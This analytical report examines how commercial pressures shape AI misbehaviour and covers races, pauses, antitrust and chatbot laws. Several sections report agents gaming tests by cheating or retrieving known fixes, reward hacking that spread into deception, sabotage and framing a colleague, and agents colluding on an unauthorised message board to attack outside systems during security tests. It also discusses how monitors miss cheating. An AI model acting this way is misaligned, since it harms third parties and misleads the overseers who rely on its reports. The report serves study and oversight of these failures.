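The same attempts can produce very different results depending on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. Three succeed honestly, two fail and five pass by cheating. The success rate is 30% if the evaluator counts the cheats as failures, 60% (three of five) if it discards them and 80% if it counts them as successes. The model's time horizon is therefore below 16 hours under the first rule and above it under the other two. Discarding the cheats also leaves less data. For Sol, METR had no data left on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which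 is why the middle interval is so wide.

If every pass were counted, Sol's time horizon would be about 24 times as long as the one METR's standard method gives, and Sol would look far ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Under the standard method, according to Transformer, Sol was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos.

Both extremes may be wrong. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting cheats as failures can understate its ability. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, it judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

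Coding benchmarks have the same weakness. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used an AI auditor to examine how Claude Opus 4.8 had solved problems on SWE-bench Pro. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Opus retrieved an existing fix in 63% of its successful solutions. Its scores dropped sharply when Cursor cut off access to the internet and to the projects' later history. A customer may want an agent to look up a known fix, but doing so in a test overstates the agent's ability to solve problems that have no known fix.

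When nobody checks how agents passed their tasks, developers have an incentive to tolerate cheating. A developer that trains its agent not to cheat lowers the agent's score, while a rival that does nothing keeps its own. METR's standard method reverses this incentive because a model gets no credit for a task it cheats on, even if it could have done the task honestly. Whether the market rewards cheating therefore depends partly on how carefully evaluators check for it.

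### Whether cheating spreads to other behaviour

In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model which had learned to cheat on programming tests also misbehaved in unrelated tests. They had given the model knowledge of some ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks of the kind Anthropic uses for its products. Rogero lists deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research among the resulting behaviours. Further training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

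Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. The model still learned to cheat, but it was less likely to develop the wider misbehaviour, perhaps because it was no longer learning to disobey. Researchers do not fully understand why this works, and later studies have found that the protection is incomplete.

Researchers outside Anthropic could not inspect its training methods. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, therefore repeated the experiment with public tools in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used two OLMo models from the non-profit Allen Institute and two GPT-OSS models from OpenAI. In one version, they described three ways to cheat and asked the models not to use them. All four models learned to cheat in most training runs.

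In another version, the models were given about 70,000 artificial documents describing the tricks before training, and their instructions did not mention cheating. Both OLMo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The OLMo models then scored 5.7% to 12.8% on an overall measure of misalignment. In one test, they framed a colleague in 15% to 65% of cases.

The link between cheating and misalignment was inconsistent. The larger OLMo model became clearly more misaligned than a copy trained the same way but without the loopholes. The result for the smaller OLMo model was less certain because its copy had also drifted towards misalignment. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the explicit descriptions, the larger GPT-OSS model became less misaligned. For two models, reading the documents raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning, which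 had not happened at Anthropic.

The replication supports half of the original finding. Rewarding models for passing tests reliably taught several of them to cheat, but how far the habit spread depended on the model and the details of training. If the same is true of commercial systems, models from rival developers could all tend to cheat, but the worst consequences might not appear in all of them.

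### Intrusions during security tests

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. No person had told them to. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed a breach, OpenAI linked the attack to its agents. It explained the causes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

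OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Most of those on the board at the time took part anyway, although a few refused.

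The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board during the attack. As in the table of training rounds, an agent that couldn't pass honestly could gain only by cheating.

The agents had found a way to produce the required answers within hours, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the attack did not raise the agents' scores. This behaviour is hard to explain unless the agents had learned to care about the measure itself.

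OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. All three incidents involved tests run with Irregular, an outside contractor. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access and were in a simulation. But the models did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and they treated real systems as part of the exercise.

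The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems belonged to a real company and continued. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic, which was assessing its own products, judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", but Opus 4.7's decision to continue is hard to reconcile with that judgment.

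Agents from Meta and Google also reached outside systems without authorisation during tests in 2026, so the problem was not confined to two developers.

### What caused the intrusions

A shared contractor, Irregular, best explains Anthropic's three cases. If Irregular's test environment had been sealed, the break-ins could not have happened as they did, whatever incentives had shaped the models. But a shared contractor does not explain the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke through its restrictions, or why three models from one company behaved differently once they had signs that their targets were real.

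OpenAI's account suggests that what training rewarded contributed to the attack. During a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their environment. Training reinforced this behaviour, and OpenAI says this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the security tests. OpenAI also thinks that training agents to work in teams taught some of them to communicate where they were not supposed to.

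Still, no customer had asked for the tests, and OpenAI never intended to release the main model. Commercial pressure can explain why a developer wants agents that persist with difficult tasks, but an ambitious laboratory with no customers might want the same. OpenAI had also run the tests without some of the monitoring it used elsewhere. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The weak monitoring was OpenAI's own failure, which a rival under the same commercial pressure could have avoided.

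A shared technique is enough to produce the cheating, though not necessarily the attacks. Reinforcement learning on flawed tests taught Golechha and colleagues' models to cheat, even though the researchers had no product to sell. Shared data may also contribute. The OLMo models learned tricks from documents, and the researchers think similar descriptions may already be in the text developers train on. But the documents did not usually make a model more inclined to cheat until training rewarded cheating.

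Differences between models also mattered. In the UK AI Security Institute's own test runs, 17 of 19 unsanctioned actions came from one developer's model and 2 from another's. If both models had the same number of runs and each action was independent, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. One run can include several related actions, which would weaken the evidence. Even so, the split is more uneven than we would expect if a shared incentive affected every developer equally.

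Stronger conclusions would require access that outsiders rarely have. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, search their training data for similar behaviour and remove parts of that data to see what changes. If the same kinds of task caused cheating at several companies, that would be much stronger evidence of a common target than any single incident.

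### Whether customers punish cheating

An agent that fakes its results is a bad product. Zhong and colleagues quote a programmer who complained that an assistant "just casually deleted my test file" instead of fixing the bug. METR argued in 2025 that cheating harms users and therefore developers' profits, so companies have a reason to stop it. Because agents from several companies still cheated, METR inferred that the problem might be hard to solve.

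Some evidence suggests that this pressure works. Newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the impossible tasks, though the study did not establish why. Cursor's audit shows that a business whose product depends on these models has a reason to check how they earned their scores. OpenAI also gives its customers protections its own tests had lacked. When it ran its models with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, their tendency to attack infrastructure during the same security test could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI is also expanding its use of graders that reward agents for stopping safely or reporting a broken task, but this followed a public breach, so it is better evidence of pressure from embarrassment than from lost sales.

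Customers can punish cheating only if they notice it, and cheating is harder to detect in more difficult work. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that an AI judge was highly effective at spotting clear cases. On the impossible tasks, AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating in short problems but only 42% to 65% in the larger projects, which are closer to what companies sell agents to do.

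Punishing a model for the cheating that a monitor catches can also teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR therefore suggested in 2025 that developers fix the flawed test instead of penalising the model. A year later, METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, because this meant OpenAI's monitoring would probably catch worse tendencies too. METR would worry more if the next models appeared much better behaved. Flattery poses a similar problem, because newer models resist one way of asking for agreement but give in to others.

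Rewarding agents for stopping to report a problem can also make them give up on tasks they might have solved. Suppose training gives a reward of 1 for a pass, nothing for a cheat that the monitor catches, and r for stopping to report a problem. If the monitor catches a share q of cheats and the rest pass, cheating earns 1 − q on average. On an impossible task, stopping earns more than cheating only if r is greater than 1 − q. But stopping also earns more than an honest attempt at any task where the agent's chance of success is below r. If the monitor catches half of all cheats, r must exceed 0.5, and the agent will then give up on any task it expects to solve less than half the time.

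A company that sells agents to finish long tasks has little reason to want one that gives up so easily. OpenAI's graders can avoid part of this conflict by rewarding an agent only when it correctly identifies a broken task, but the developer must then know which tasks are broken. The conflict may also be milder in practice, since Zhong and colleagues found that giving agents the option to give up lowered their scores on solvable problems relatively little.

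## Release deadlines, safety pledges that depend on rivals, and pauses

Time pressure is the commercial incentive most likely to affect the whole industry, because every developer gains by releasing a strong model before its rivals, whether it earns money from subscriptions, software or advertising. The incentives that encourage flattery apply mainly to companies that seek users' approval, and those that encourage cheating on tests apply mainly to companies that sell agents.

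Pressure to meet release deadlines raises the chance that some fault gets through, but the fault can differ between companies. One company that cuts its testing short may miss flattery, while another may miss an agent that breaks out of its test environment. Failures at several companies can therefore cluster in time even when they look unrelated.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled this pressure mathematically. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

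A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Consider a case with two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, in which neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both start at complete safety (s = 1), each has an even chance of winning. A team that lowers s by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point, a gain of 0.01 × s × e. It also adds one percentage point of disaster risk in the half of cases it would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. At s = 1 the gain is 0.01, so the team benefits from cutting safety. Its rival has the same incentive, and both keep cutting until s = 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal.

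Neither team has gained an advantage, but the risk of disaster has risen from zero to 50%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, gives a formula for each team's average payoff. In this case the payoff is half the expected safety level, so racing cuts it from 0.5 to 0.25 for both teams.

If enmity is only 0.5, a team gains 0.005 and loses 0.005 by making the first cut to safety, so neither team has a reason to make it. In general, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose a safety level of s = µ/(en), or complete safety if this is above 1. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to other cases with µ = 1.

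| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level, s, equals Δ/e up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses s = 0.3, because a rival that dropped every precaution could then only draw level. AI companies publish benchmark scores and compete on public leaderboards, so they are probably closest to this case (the bottom row).

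Adding teams also raises the risk in every row. In this model, a new competitor makes all the existing ones less careful, which weakens the hope that many suppliers will average out each other's faults. An exception occurs when skill matters far more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk then falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win against more opponents.

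The model has a single finish line, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Real companies release AI systems every few months, and a trailing company's product can also do harm. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants in a race with several rounds responded to their opponent's previous choice and were more inclined to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. This gives some support to the idea that rivals' conduct affects caution, although the participants were not running companies and nobody could be hurt.

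### When rivals can cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, researchers then at OpenAI, were more hopeful in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They accepted that competition could lead AI companies to spend too little on safety, but noted that drug companies also gain by being early and do not all neglect safety. They thought the most plausible reason was that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. They also doubted that the first company to release a product always gains much, since later ones can copy its research and learn from its mistakes.

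They identified five conditions that make cooperation easier: trust, a large shared gain from cooperating, little to lose if the other side cheats, little to gain by cheating, and a large shared loss if everyone cheats. Each corresponds to a term in a simple comparison. Let p be the probability that a rival is careful. A company does better by being careful too if

p·A + (1 − p)·B > p·C + (1 − p)·D

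where A is its payoff if both are careful, B if only it is, C if only the rival is, and D if neither is. Trust raises p. The other four conditions raise A, raise B, lower C and lower D.

Suppose a developer gets 3 if both it and its rival take care, 0 if only the rival rushes, 3.5 if it alone rushes and 2 if both rush. It then does better by rushing whatever the rival does, even if it trusts the rival to take care. People who call a race unavoidable usually have this situation, the prisoner's dilemma, in mind. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that description, arguing that racing brings risks for the racer, promises less than its supporters think and makes opponents more likely to race.

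Such risks can change whether a company should be careful. Suppose that each careless company causes accidents that reduce both companies' payoffs by 1 on average. The payoffs become A = 3, B = −1, C = 2.5 and D = 0, and a company should be careful if it thinks the probability p that its rival will be careful is above two thirds. Outside inspection could then make being careful the better choice by raising p. Askell and colleagues recommended opening development to more oversight, along with joint research on safety, rewards for meeting standards and correcting false beliefs about the race.

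### Shortened tests and late reports

The clearest public account of shortened testing is *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), by Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times. It reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had only days to assess new models, compared with months for GPT-4. Some testers had less than a week before the planned release of o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

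Google and xAI were both late with safety documents. *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (TechCrunch, 2025) noted that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Google published the report some weeks later. In May 2025, xAI missed its own deadline for a finished safety framework, according to *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (TechCrunch, 2025).

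These three companies make money in different ways, which is consistent with a shared incentive to release early. But a company that publishes a report late may still have run the tests, and automated tests may cover in a day what once took people weeks. Only the account of OpenAI is directly about how much time there was to look for faults.

### Pledges with a clause about rivals

Several developers have published rules for handling dangerous models, and some of these rules depend on what competitors do. In its 2025 update to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

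If Anthropic is ahead of its rivals, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) requires it to "delay AI development and deployment as needed", as quoted in *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*. The delay lasts until Anthropic has a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" or loses its lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that this version dropped an earlier pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate.

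The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework warned that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) depends on rivals less directly. It reserves its most serious category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so a model could fall outside that category once a rival's product offered the same help.

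Clauses like these can spread one company's lapse to the others. Suppose three companies all have safeguards rated 8 out of 10. If one drops to 4, and the clauses let the other two stay just above the weakest rival, they can drop to 5. If they do, the average falls from 8 to 4.7. Without the clauses, it would have fallen only to 6.7. OpenAI's conditions should slow this process, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

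A clause tied to a company's lead has a different weakness. It works much like the leader in the race model, which takes more precautions the further it is ahead of the second team. In that model, with µ = 1, the average lead falls from a third with two teams to a sixth with five. If AI companies' leads also shrink as more companies compete, the clause will require the shortest delays when competition is closest, which is also when companies have most reason to hurry.

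The companies have a serious argument for such clauses. If a rival already sells a model that helps people make a weapon, a company protects fewer people by blocking the same help in its own model, and a careful company that stops entirely may leave AI development to careless ones. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the world will need powerful, aligned AI to defend itself against dangerous AI. Pachocki also warned against using that need as an excuse for recklessness.

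A rival's lapse gives a developer much less reason to relax its checks on misaligned behaviour than its safeguards against misuse. A criminal who can get instructions from one chatbot gains little from a second, but an agent that attacks other people's computers still does harm even if another company's agent does the same.

### Calls to slow down

In the summer of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents gave the leading companies a reason to test whether they could stop racing each other. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI researchers had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". One of them, Leo Gao, compared a coming explosion in AI capability to a runaway nuclear reaction and said survival required coordination. Altman said the industry might have to control its pace to give society time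 to prepare.

Pachocki went further in his 6 September essay *An Alien Mind*. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that he believed no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer. OpenAI had released its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, three days earlier. On the day of the essay, OpenAI announced that its research organisation was getting 3.1 days of work from agents for each day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

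Six days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The evaluators would check whether companies kept their promises, which would help build the trust that cooperation requires.

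Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk supported the call but thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding them back would relieve the pressure to release early but not the pressure to build. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

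Others refused to back an industry-wide slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Meta's chief executive implied one was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own delay of a model as evidence that companies could act alone. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, also disagreed. Nvidia makes chips and earns less if customers train fewer models.

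President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto writes, while China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back. Both governments were thinking about national power, so part of the pressure to hurry would remain even without commercial incentives.

### What the companies stopped

Four pauses took place between the summer and the end of November. The details come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026), and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

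| When | Company | What it stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models nearing release | Two weeks |
| Summer | Anthropic | Outside security tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Unclear |
| November | Anthropic | The first stage of training its next flagship model | At least six weeks |

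OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* noted that it was still unclear at the end of November whether the September pause had ended.

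All of these pauses were unilateral, and OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped work without a promise that the other would too. In the simplest version of the prisoner's dilemma, neither company should ever do this. OpenAI's September pause followed an agent's unauthorised use of the internet, so embarrassment or fear of further incidents may have mattered more to the company than avoiding a delay. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the November delay, so it is the better test of whether a company will slow down voluntarily.

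The November delay was also limited, because Anthropic continued smaller-scale research that Amodei expected to make up some of the lost time. The company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety-related work and said it would extend the delay if they had not made enough progress by January.

### Whether rivals gained

Lotz reports that both companies say slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage, but neither has published an estimate of its size. As a rough calculation, if the length of task that leading agents can complete doubles every four months, a competitor that carries on as normal would extend it by about 27% during a six-week pause and about 8% during a two-week pause. The paused company would fall behind by less if its other research continued.

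Competitors kept releasing models, as Arena's additions in September and October show. OpenAI also kept releasing products, and a headline listed by Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports its launch of GPT-6 Cyber on 6 November. A company that pauses training can keep selling what it has already built, so it may not lose revenue until its next model is late. Yahoo Finance expected any effect of a longer Anthropic pause to show in the second half of 2027, according to the Chinese version of the UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

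Anthropic's shares, listed on 19 November, rose 16% to $106.45 on the day Amodei announced the delay. The same day, a broker gave the shares a favourable rating and they joined an MSCI index, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

A slowdown may even suit the companies that are ahead. The journalist Reed Albergotti argued that each new generation of models costs far more than the last, so a slower race gives investors a clearer route to profit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives were driving a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning it. In the race model, too, a team with a comfortable lead takes more care. The pauses therefore show that a leader with room to slow down can resist competitive pressure, but they are weaker evidence about what a company in third or fourth place would do.

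### Speed limits

Along with the November delay, Anthropic announced that after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later ones more capable. Amodei proposed that the law require an initial wait of roughly 60 to 90 days for models much more powerful than their predecessors. Safety research would be partly exempt.

The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limiting how far AI may surpass human intelligence and raising that limit as safety methods improved. They suggested tracking capability with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

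Such a limit could repeat the problem it is meant to solve. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare across companies and miss gains from letting a model reason in steps before it answers. If a legal limit were based on perplexity, every developer would have a reason to seek capability gains that the scores miss. Altman and Brockman did not propose a way to enforce their limit.

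### Antitrust limits on a joint slowdown

If pausing alone is costly, rivals could pause together, but American law makes that risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts automatically condemn some agreements, including those whose only purpose is to restrict output, but weigh the benefits to competition against the harm when an agreement is part of a legitimate collaboration.

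A promise to slow development together could count as a restriction on output under antitrust law, and a good motive might not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that it would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. An AI company that defends a joint slowdown as a way to prevent a race to the bottom would be making a similar argument.

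The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Holland & Knight contrasts a joint slowdown with joint investment in safety research by companies that still set their own timetables. Askell and colleagues similarly wrote in 2019 that companies could cooperate on a level of safety while still competing in research. They also noted that cooperation draws legal suspicion because companies in a price war would like to cooperate to end it too, at their customers' expense.

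OpenAI asked Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would be legal (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*). Amodei wanted the government to issue a narrow antitrust waiver. But OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, which OpenAI had already been doing for weeks (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

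Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because the combination could shut out new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected for a similar reason. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

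Several current and former officials think the companies can cooperate on safety without an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any company with a concern, and that the department was considering new guidance. A 2014 policy statement already allows companies to share technical information about cyberattacks. The statement does not settle whether they may agree on how fast to develop AI or when to release it, the agreements that would relieve time pressure.

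Developers that coordinate a slowdown risk being sued. ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that, by 21 September, a lawsuit had accused the four companies of illegally coordinating a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers. Lawyers were still debating in mid-November whether existing law was enough, including in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

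The uncertainty is an obstacle for companies that want to slow down together, because they need an agreement that a court might strike down. But each company can lower its safeguards in response to a rival without any agreement. A government can remove the obstacle by setting the pace by law, since companies that obey the same law have not formed a cartel.

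## Rules, liability and revenue models that change what pays

Governments, courts and customers can also change which behaviour earns money. Rules and liability can make a fault less profitable for every company at once. Companies can adopt different revenue models so that they no longer all gain from the same fault. Tests and audits can reveal faults that customers cannot see, so that customers can reward the companies that avoid them.

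Reducing a shared incentive has different effects from making incentives differ. In the earlier example, five developers each have a 10% risk and share a cause that is present 10% of the time. A rule might make that cause half as common. Alternatively, two of the five might change how they earn money and be affected by a separate cause instead, equally strong and common but independent of the first.

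| | Each developer's risk | Chance that all five systems are bad |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10% | 3.3% |
| Rule halves how often the shared cause occurs | 6.1% | 1.6% |
| Two companies come under a separate cause | 10% | 0.33% |

Someone who uses one system benefits more from the rule than from companies having different incentives, but the reverse is true for someone who relies on several systems. A rule that lists forbidden behaviour can also create a new common cause of misalignment, because every company may train against the list and neglect the same faults outside it.

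### California's companion-chatbot laws

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and to have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. It also requires operators to give users they know to be minors a reminder every three hours to take a break.

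None of these requirements affects training targets, so a company could comply with all of them and still train its chatbot to maximise engagement. An earlier version of the bill would also have required outside audits with public summaries, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*, but the final law does not.

It is also unclear which products the law covers. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but a general assistant can help with a spreadsheet and then comfort someone after a breakup. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns of continuing uncertainty about such products.

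In September 2026, California replaced the rules for minors with a stricter law, SB 1119. Most of its requirements start in July 2027, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026). Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the default settings for users under 18 turn off push notifications and most memory of past conversations, and limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

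SB 1119 also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from flattering a child out of proportion to the context, discouraging breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return often, or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. Training for engagement could produce these behaviours.

An earlier draft targeted the incentive more directly by defining sycophancy as validating a user "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026). To prove that, a prosecutor would probably have needed internal evidence, such as A/B test results. The final wording should be easier to enforce because a prosecutor can establish disproportionate flattery from a transcript. But it may miss a chatbot that takes a child's side in every quarrel without praising the child.

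The final law might still affect training indirectly. It allows operators to use children's personal information for only a few purposes, such as providing or maintaining a service the child requested. That could stop a company from training on children's conversations to increase engagement, unless such training counts as maintaining the service.

### China's rules on emotional chatbots

China's rules, in force since 15 July 2026, apply to users of all ages. They cover services offered to the public in China that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction (Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they exclude work assistants and question-answering services that don't provide such interaction.

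Providers must not cater to users excessively, induce emotional dependence or design a service to cause addiction. The ban on designing for addiction comes closer to restricting what a model is trained to do than anything in SB 243, since a reward signal is part of a product's design. The rules on training data mainly concern lawful sources, labelling and content, not which model behaviour the provider rewards. However, providers generally need separate consent to train on sensitive personal information from users' conversations.

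China's rules also address goodbyes more directly than California's. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation. This seems to prohibit "before you go, I want to say one more thing", the most effective tactic in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. SB 1119 may not prohibit it, because a chatbot using it neither discourages a break nor asks the child to return. Time reminders would not help much, because China requires them every two hours for users who show signs of dependence, and the tactic kept people for less than two minutes.

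Xin Yanyan, a researcher interviewed in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), said that regulators still need to turn the principles into auditable product designs. Until they do, companies may interpret "excessive catering" differently. This makes the rule less predictable, but it could also keep companies from all optimising against the same narrow definition.

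### Lawsuits over deaths

Lawsuits can reach products that a statute leaves out, because they do not depend on a regulator's list of covered services or forbidden phrases. Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). SB 1119 is known as Adam's Law after him. Families have also brought wrongful-death suits against Character.AI.

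These are allegations, and the companies' liability depends on what the families can prove. CBN's *After Teen's Death, California Passes 'Adam's Law' to Regulate AI Chatbots* quotes Adam's father describing ChatGPT to Congress as "always validating". If a court linked a death to that kind of behaviour, every developer would have a financial reason to examine the training that produces it. But a company can also reduce its legal risk by improving crisis responses without reducing everyday flattery.

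Lawsuits work better for rare, severe harms than for small harms spread over many people. If flattering advice makes someone less willing to apologise to a sister, that person is unlikely to sue, and the sister has no obvious claim either.

### A duty of loyalty

Lange's argument that developers owe loyalty to people who rely on their assistants could affect training more directly than any of these laws or lawsuits. Lange distinguishes three kinds of measure that a developer might use:

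- Measures that track benefit to the user create no conflict, and loyalty requires the developer to optimise them.
- Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect measure of users' interests. Relying on them is at first a failure of competence, but it becomes disloyal if the developer leaves a known fault in place because fixing it would reduce engagement.
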